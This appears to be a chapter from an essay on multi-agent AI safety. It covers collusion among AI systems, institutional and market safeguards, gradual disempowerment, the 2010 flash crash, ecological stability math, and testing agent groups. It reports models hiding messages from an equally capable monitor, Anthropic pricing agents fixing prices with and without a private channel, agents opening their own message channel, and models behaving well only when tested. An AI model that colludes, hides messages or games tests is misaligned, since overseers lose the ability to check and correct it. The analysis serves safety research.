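Yudkowsky's example of the staple maker and its inspector shows how an AI system might bribe the one meant to check it. Drexler had argued in 2019 that such deals are fragile and that designers can easily prevent them. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed even if some refuse to take part. Designers can reverse each of these conditions.

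Suppose a government wants a superintelligent answer to a difficult question. In Drexler's design, several different systems propose answers and several others look for flaws. Any one critic can expose a deception, so a plot works only if all of them join it. Each system is a fixed copy with no memory of earlier questions, so it can't build trust or repay a favour. The systems also receive different information, so each is unsure what the others know. Drexler notes that designers would want much of this anyway, because a varied panel gives better answers.

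Some people worry that superintelligent systems would work out that others like them exist and cooperate without communicating. Drexler replies that they would also work out that some of the others differ from them and have opposing tasks, and that joining a plot is therefore risky.

This is a good argument about panels that answer questions, but it depends on real variety among the agents, and the evidence on correlated errors suggests there is little. Developers also give agents memory and shared workspaces because these make the agents more useful. When a critic reports a flaw that the proposer denies, somebody still has to decide which is right.

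Monitoring what the systems write to one another may not be enough either. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which one model tried to hide a message to another in ordinary text while a third, equally capable model monitored the text. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at both hiding and detecting messages.

Markets are much harder to protect than panels. Anthropic had three to eight agents play a pricing game in which sellers pay the same wholesale price and compete for customers, and told each agent to maximise its own profit. Sellers who compete keep undercutting one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched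 one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Identical prices don't prove collusion by themselves, because fierce competition also drives identical sellers to the same price. Collusion shows in how far the price stays above cost. It is easy to see why agents might keep it there without talking. Suppose *n* sellers share the profit from a high price equally, and after each round they will meet again with probability *w*. A seller that undercuts the rest takes all the profit once, but then a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Keeping the price high pays at least as well when:

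*w* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold is 67% for three sellers and 87.5% for eight. More sellers therefore make collusion harder, as Drexler said, but sellers who change their prices every hour are almost certain to meet again. A market also has most of the other conditions on his list, since the sellers do similar work and can all see the prices.

Simpler software has probably done this already, without being told to cooperate. In 2017, many German petrol stations adopted programs that adjusted prices automatically. According to the study that Hammond and colleagues cite, profit margins rose by 9% in markets with competing stations, and by 28% in markets with only two.

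### Institutions for agents

Evans and colleagues think that safety should come mainly from institutions rather than from each agent's good character. Developers now train models largely by having people reward good answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt this can work for billions of agents. Their alternative, "institutional alignment", gives agents roles with clear duties. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, lawyer and juror are well defined, no matter who fills them.

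Evans and colleagues propose that a labour department's AI check a company's hiring software for unfair treatment, and that a court's AI check the executive branch's risk assessments. Each AI would have values suited to its role, such as transparency or due process. They compare this arrangement to the US Constitution, which sets branches of government against one another.

The proposal needs institutions that make different mistakes. If the hiring software and the labour department's auditor run on the same model, the auditor may approve decisions it would have made itself. Opposing human lawyers in a court case have separate careers, reputations and clients, so each has a reason to attack the other's argument. Designers would have to give AI agents opposing incentives and check that those incentives worked.

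In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a "sandbox economy", a set of digital markets where agents trade with one another and people control the links to the ordinary economy. The agents might use their own currency, with limits on exchanging it, so that a crisis in their markets would reach people's savings more slowly. The sandbox can't be completely closed, because agents that never affect the outside world are useless. No single company can decide how open it will be, because that depends on what everyone else connects to it.

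Tomašev and colleagues fill in many of the details in *Distributional AGI Safety*, which proposes four layers of protection:

- **Market rules:** Each agent has a registered identity tied to a legal owner. Before a risky job, it pays a deposit that it loses if it acts maliciously or carelessly. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates pays a fee for the trouble it causes others, and automatic brakes slow or stop trading when something looks wrong.
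- **Standards for each agent:** An agent must resist manipulation and allow authorised people to stop it before it can enter the market.
- **Monitoring:** Independent overseers watch for collusion and for groups that suddenly become more capable. They keep some of their warning thresholds secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.
- **Law and insurance:** Courts assign liability, insurers charge more for dangerous agents, and regulators prevent any group from gathering too much power.

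Tomašev and colleagues say these layers would be robust if they mostly fail for different reasons. That assumption failed for the five checkers. The four layers may share a weakness if similar models run the traders, the AI overseer that decides who loses a deposit, and the AI judge that checks whether a job meets its contract.

Competition also works against the safeguards. Safety checks cost money and slow an agent down, so a careful agent may lose business to a careless one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but this only works if customers value the certificates, and risk can't always be measured in advance. People with better assistants may also gain at the expense of everyone else, since early studies suggest that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users.

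Agents may not stay in the official market either. In the July 2026 incident, agents that OpenAI had intended to work alone found their own way to exchange messages. The market also needs someone to run the register, collect the deposits and apply the brakes. A company, government or group of agents that took control of this central system could turn off the protections or use them against others.

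### Harm that nobody intends

All of these safeguards work by finding an agent or group that is doing something wrong. Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes how a catastrophe could happen without any such agent or group. In his scenario, companies first use AI to advise their managers and then to replace them. Those that automate fastest win customers from the rest. Soon the automated companies trade mostly with one another, too quickly for regulators to follow. They supply so many basic needs that people can't shut them down, and they gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

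Critch called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning it would lead to much the same result whichever agents took part. If one company refused to automate, a competitor would take its place. Improving or removing a single agent would therefore do little good.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that much of this story is about AI systems that fail to do what people want. Shareholders don't want to suffocate, and good AI advisers would warn them. This is a strong reply to the story's final stages, where the companies seem to serve nobody, but a weaker one to the early stages. Every owner may understand the danger and still lose by being the only one to hold back, as on an unregulated pasture.

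*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, pay for work equals about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, resign or refuse an order. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, people might keep the vote and other formal rights but lose the leverage behind them.

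In the milder version of this future, people grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live. Either could happen even if the AIs that replace companies' staff and automate governments' armies do exactly what they are told.

Institutions may not be able to protect people by checking one another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, Kulveit and colleagues argue, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens would rely on the government for their income, and it would no longer need their taxes. Influence between institutions can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape policy and public attitudes. And since every institution has the same reasons to adopt AI, they may all change in the same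 direction.

States that rely on oil revenue are a partial test of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states tend to respond less to their citizens. But Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. Norway still needs its people to work and fight, however, so its situation is only a mild version of the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

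*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios on different grounds, noting that they share an assumption, stated or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may well be wrong. Millions of people who lost their jobs could still vote, strike and protest for years before they became powerless, and governments might slow AI down in response. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to resist such measures, and that a country that held back alone would fall behind others. These obstacles would make it harder for a public reaction to succeed, but they don't show that it would fail.

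Even a single obedient model, rented to every company and government, could produce the same result, because the pressure comes from competition between the institutions that use it. More AI companies would not relieve that pressure and might increase it.

### Two worst cases and who would answer for them

The worst outcome with one agent is a singleton with bad goals, and the worst outcome with many is a destructive competition that nobody can stop. Either could be permanent. A bad singleton could block every attempt to replace it. Nobody has that power in a competition, so groups that see the danger can try to form an agreement or build a refuge. But no single participant could end the competition by changing its mind. If people control a singleton, they might be persuaded or die, whereas replacing the head of one competing company changes very little. One side may also win the competition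 and become a singleton, so choosing many agents doesn't rule out a singleton with bad goals.

Holding someone responsible for harm could be hard in both cases, for different reasons. If a singleton did great harm, people would probably know who had built or controlled it, but no court would be strong enough to punish them. Where many agents compete, courts may be strong enough but have no clear defendant. Suppose a hospital's agent orders a drug through a broker's agent, which buys it from a supplier's agent. Each agent shortens the instructions a little, and a patient receives the wrong dose. The combined changes caused the harm, and every company involved may have taken reasonable care.

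Hammond and colleagues distinguish two legal difficulties in such cases. A court may find nobody liable for what one agent did, because judges have decided few cases about what developers and users should expect of AI agents. If several parties are liable, the court then has to divide the blame. Joint and several liability deals with this by letting the patient claim the full amount from any one company, which must then recover the others' shares. Tomašev and colleagues also point to company law, which treats a firm as one legal person even when many employees contributed to the harm. To treat a group of agents in the same way, courts would need to be able to tell which agents belonged to it.

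These tools work for a wrong dose, but not for a slow change in who runs the economy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or event behind it. It suggests that much of the response would have to come after companies adopt AI, by managing AI's place in society and making sure people can still meet their needs.

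### Safeguards that help in both cases

Some measures are useful whether advanced AI turns out to be one agent or many. The clearest example is a reliable way to stop an agent, although with many agents it must also stop any work the agent has passed to others. Narrow permissions limit the damage either kind of system can do, and tamper-proof records help people find out what happened. Limits on how much computing power one party can control make it harder for anyone to create a singleton and for a group of agents to dominate a market.

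Using checks that work in different ways also helps in both cases. A bank could combine an AI monitor with a human auditor and a fixed spending limit in ordinary software. The spending limit is crude, but it applies regardless of the justification given for a payment, and it doesn't share the AI model's blind spots. This combination would improve safety more than adding four more monitors based on similar models.

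Kulveit and colleagues propose measures to preserve human influence, such as tracking how many major business decisions AI makes, taxing AI revenue and making democratic decisions faster. These measures would also be worth having under a single powerful AI. But Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps that need international agreement.

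Other measures reduce one danger and increase the other. Releasing powerful models for anyone to download makes a monopoly less likely, but it increases the number of people who could cause a catastrophe alone. A world authority strong enough to end a race between AI companies could become a singleton itself. Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving several independent bodies the power to investigate and intervene. This would make such an authority harder to capture but also slower to act, and a race may leave little time.

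## Is a society of agents harder to predict than a single agent?

Anyone who sets a spending limit or an automatic brake for AI agents has to predict what those agents might do. How accurate the prediction can be depends on whether it concerns the next action, the final outcome, or the general pattern. In chess, these could be a player's next move, who wins, and how long tournament games usually last, regardless of who plays. A system can be easy to predict in one of these ways and nearly impossible to predict in another.

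### Predicting the win but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't predict either player's moves. In any position he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find himself. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win.

His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he can predict that they will end up at the airport, even without knowing where in the city they started. Unlike astronomers, who predict a planet's position by calculating its path step by step, he doesn't need to work out the route. His prediction relies on the friend wanting him to catch the flight, planning well enough, and knowing the city.

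We can therefore predict the outcome of a unified agent's actions if we know its goals and it is good at achieving them. But if the friend secretly wanted the passenger to miss the flight, the passenger's forecast would be wrong, and the more skilled the friend was, the more reliably it would be wrong.

Nobody can state what an AI model is trying to achieve as exactly as the rules of chess define a win. Researchers have fitted preference rankings that predict most of a model's choices between two options, but those preferences failed to work as incentives. Models also make more random errors on longer tasks. In tests, a model that behaved well only because it expected to be tested would look the same as one with good goals.

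The forecast also depends on a difference in strength. If Kasparov plays someone equally good, we know what both players want but can't predict who will win. So a world of several powerful unified agents with known, conflicting goals could be much harder to predict than a world with one.

### Averages and patterns

Some things are predictable even though they have no goals. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Belief in Intelligence* contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine. Someone who knows the odds of every bounce can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict that he will win without also knowing that he is trying to.

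Large groups can be predictable in the same way as the pinball machine. Suppose 1,000 agents each independently have a 10% chance of asking for extra computing power in a given minute. Nobody can say which agents will ask, but 19 times out of 20, between about 81 and 119 of them will. With 100,000 agents, the number will usually be within 2% of 10,000. Insurers use the same arithmetic to set premiums without knowing whose house will burn down. This arithmetic fails when the agents have a common reason to act, as in correlated failure, because their deviations then add up instead of cancelling.

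Hayek (1974), in *The Pretence of Knowledge*, doubted that economists could learn much from averages. He borrowed a distinction from the scientist Warren Weaver. In "unorganized complexity", knowing how often each kind of part occurs is enough. In "organized complexity", the result also depends on how the parts are connected, so statistics about them can't replace knowledge of each one. Hayek classed markets as organized complexity because the price of tin, for example, depends on scattered knowledge that no observer can collect.

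Hayek thought "pattern prediction" was still possible. He compared it to watching a ball game between players of about equal skill. A spectator who knew the state of every player's heart, lungs and attention at each moment could perhaps predict the score, but nobody can find all this out. The spectator can still tell quite soon which game it is and what kinds of action to expect. Such predictions are modest, but they have some content because events can prove them wrong. Hayek concluded that governments should act more like gardeners, who provide the right conditions for growth, than like craftsmen, who shape a product.

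Hayek blamed the limits on missing data. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a later paper on his method, adds that the theory may also be incomplete, in which case even perfect data would not yield a full explanation. This second problem may matter more for AI agents. A company can record every message its agents send, which no economist could do for the tin market, but it has no theory for using those records to forecast what the agents will do.

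### When actions feed on one another

Feedback often makes a society more regular, as when a rising price eases a shortage of tin. But it can also amplify a disturbance, and averages then become a poor basis for prediction.

Suppose every sale in a market prompts *m* further sales on average. One initial sale then leads to a total of:

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

If *m* is 0.5, the total is 2 sales, and if *m* is 0.9, it is 10. If *m* reaches 1, the chain has no natural end. An observer who has measured *m* as 0.9, give or take 0.05, knows the traders' behaviour quite precisely but can only place the total between about 7 and 20.

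### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen, with no news to explain either movement. The staffs of two American financial regulators wrote the official account together, the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*.

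Prices had already been falling that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

At first, other traders bought the futures being sold. Some were high-frequency traders, whose programs trade extremely quickly and avoid holding much for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit when two markets price the same thing differently. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the futures fell about 3%.

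High-frequency traders then began to pass contracts rapidly among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* cites the official account, which found that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A program that set its pace by volume would raise its sales target by about 2,400 contracts in response, even though the traders had taken almost none off the market.

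By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts in all, less than 1% of what they had offered that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When it resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

Many shares kept falling because buyers had withdrawn while sell orders continued to arrive. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites the case of Accenture, a consulting firm whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Across the market, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

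### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every futures trade on that day and the three days before it. They found that the high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash just as they had earlier in the week. A researcher who had studied these traders from Monday to Wednesday could have correctly predicted how they would respond on Thursday without foreseeing the crash. But the situation had changed. A sale of 75,000 contracts was too large for the high-frequency traders and slower market makers to absorb, because together they never held more than a net 6,000. The market makers did change their behaviour, however, so the crash was not only the result of traders behaving as usual in a new situation.

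General market conditions were not a reliable warning either. Aldrich and colleagues compared the crash with 9 August 2011, another tense day, when the futures exchange handled a record number of messages. Prices followed a very similar path during the same hour of the afternoon on both days, but there was no crash in 2011.

Even in hindsight, researchers disagree about the cause. In 2015 the American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues think his orders are very unlikely to have caused the crash, since orders like his had little or no effect on later prices. They also think nobody could have foreseen such an effect. They find the official account consistent with the data, but they also found that reports of some trades reached the market later and later as the crash began,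 and that prices recovered just after the system started to label these reports as delayed. They couldn't tell whether the delays were a cause or a symptom of the crash, or whether the five-second pause caused the recovery.

Bart Yueshen, who studied the crash with Albert Menkveld, is more hopeful about warnings. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, he reports that prices for the same shares diverged across exchanges before the crash, and that the shares affected first were the first to collapse. He suggests that measuring these gaps might give investors three to ten minutes' notice. But finding a warning sign after one crash is easier than showing that it would predict the next without many false alarms.

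The episode fits Hayek's view fairly well. Nobody predicted the minute or the price, but the exchange had foreseen that falling prices could trigger further sales and built in a trading pause for that situation. Aldrich and colleagues also made a pattern prediction. In their simulation, the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders who accept other people's offers to slower investors who trade on what they think a share is worth.

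### How many connected agents can stay stable?

Ecologists have asked a more general version of this question, which is whether a system becomes more fragile as it gains members and connections. In 1970, Gardner and Ashby simulated small systems of up to ten variables, linked at random, and found that they switched suddenly from stable to unstable as the number of links grew. Robert May (1972), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, worked out the rule for large ones. Such a system is almost certainly stable if:

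σ√(*SC*) < 1

*S* is the number of members, and *C* is the connectance, the share of possible links between members that exist. σ is the typical strength of a link, on a scale where 1 is the strength with which each member returns to its normal state when left alone. "Stable" means the whole system settles again after a small disturbance.

The square root appears because the pushes on each member partly cancel. About *SC* others push it, some up and some down, and when such pushes are random, their combined effect is proportional to the square root of their number. Disturbances grow once that effect outweighs the member's own tendency to settle.

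For 100 agents with a strength of 0.3 and a connectance of 0.1, the result is 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95, so the group is barely stable. In this model, its slowest disturbances take about 20 times as long to fade as they would in an agent on its own. For 200 agents, the result is 0.3 × √20 ≈ 1.34, so the group is unstable. The group becomes unstable above about 111 agents, even though the individual agents don't change. At a given strength, stability depends on the number of links per agent. If the larger group had half the connectance, each agent would still deal with about ten others, and the group would be as stable as the smaller one.

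May assumed that the effects were random and as likely to be positive as negative, but real relationships have more structure. When a predator population grows, its prey declines, which in turn holds back the predators. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2012) showed that such opposed effects stabilise a system, while competition and mutual benefit destabilise it. In an example from an earlier version of the paper (2011), with a strength of 0.5 and a connectance of 0.1, the limit for a stable system is 40 species with random links and 304 with predator-prey links.

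The review *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives a formula for cases in between. The formula multiplies May's measure by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between A's effect on B and B's effect on A. A group is stable if the result is below 1. The table applies the formula to the same agents as before.

| Agents | Opposed effects (ρ = −0.5) | Random effects (ρ = 0) | Matching effects (ρ = 0.5) |
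|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 1.42 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 2.01 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 2.85 |

A group in which agents restrain one another could therefore be much larger than one in which they encourage one another. Imitation reduces the possible size further, because the pushes all go the same way and none cancel out. Ten pushes of 0.3 in the same direction add up to 3, so 100 agents that copied one another would be far past the limit.

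Other critics question the approach itself. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2016) objects that May assumed the system has a workable state to return to, such as one where no species has a negative population. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) argues that even with purely random links, stability can sometimes increase with size. Large ecosystems also plainly exist. Still, according to *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited* (2026), decades of criticism haven't settled the debate.

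Nobody has measured σ or *C* for a real group of AI agents, and such a group may never be near a steady state. An unstable system can also be predictable if its direction is clear. The condition is best read as a reason to doubt that a group that behaves well at one size will still behave well at twice that size.

### Does testing one agent predict the group?

Developers mostly test AI models one at a time, which would probably have given a misleading result in Anthropic's experiment with a shared job queue. An agent that keeps asking for a place looks persistent and effective when it has the queue to itself. When every agent kept asking, there were about 20,500 requests for each accepted job in one run.

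The jam was not hard to foresee for anyone who knew how one agent behaves when it has to wait and that the others would behave the same way. Averaging works poorly with near-identical agents, but an observer can learn about the whole group by testing one member in the right situation.

How much tests of single agents reveal about a group depends on what the group does. If the agents only vote, testing them separately is enough, as long as the tester checks whether they make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine AI judges did far worse as a panel than expected from their individual scores, because they were often wrong on the same questions.

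If the agents respond to one another, the tester has to know how each would react to what the others might do. Flint and colleagues could cover every case for agents that only chose between two words, but an agent that has worked for days and read thousands of messages has far too many possible histories to cover.

Models with similar scores on solo tests can perform very differently in groups. In the hidden-profile decisions, nearly every model was almost perfect when one agent had all the facts, but groups running the same models ranged from very poor to fairly good. The solo test measured whether a model could weigh the evidence, but the groups also had to share facts that only one member knew and believe the member who reported them.

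A tester can get closer by giving a single agent scripted companions. Anthropic did this in its test with four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Mythos 5 was also the best model in the hidden-profile groups, so such tests may give some idea of which models will work well together. But scripted companions don't react to what the agent does, so these tests leave out the feedback that made the flash crash so severe.

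That leaves trials with whole groups, and these need to be about as large as the group that will do the real work. When Anthropic had swarms of agents build a game, the agents merged a smaller share of their proposed changes as the swarms grew from 10 agents to 80, and the drop was steep for the older models. A trial with 10 agents would therefore have overestimated how well a swarm of 80 would merge its changes.

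A company can repeat such trials with its own agents as often as it can afford, but it can't do so for a market in which most of the agents belong to someone else. Aldrich and colleagues had the same difficulty with the flash crash. They could reconstruct the orders to the millisecond, but they couldn't rerun the trading because they had no access to the programs that took part.
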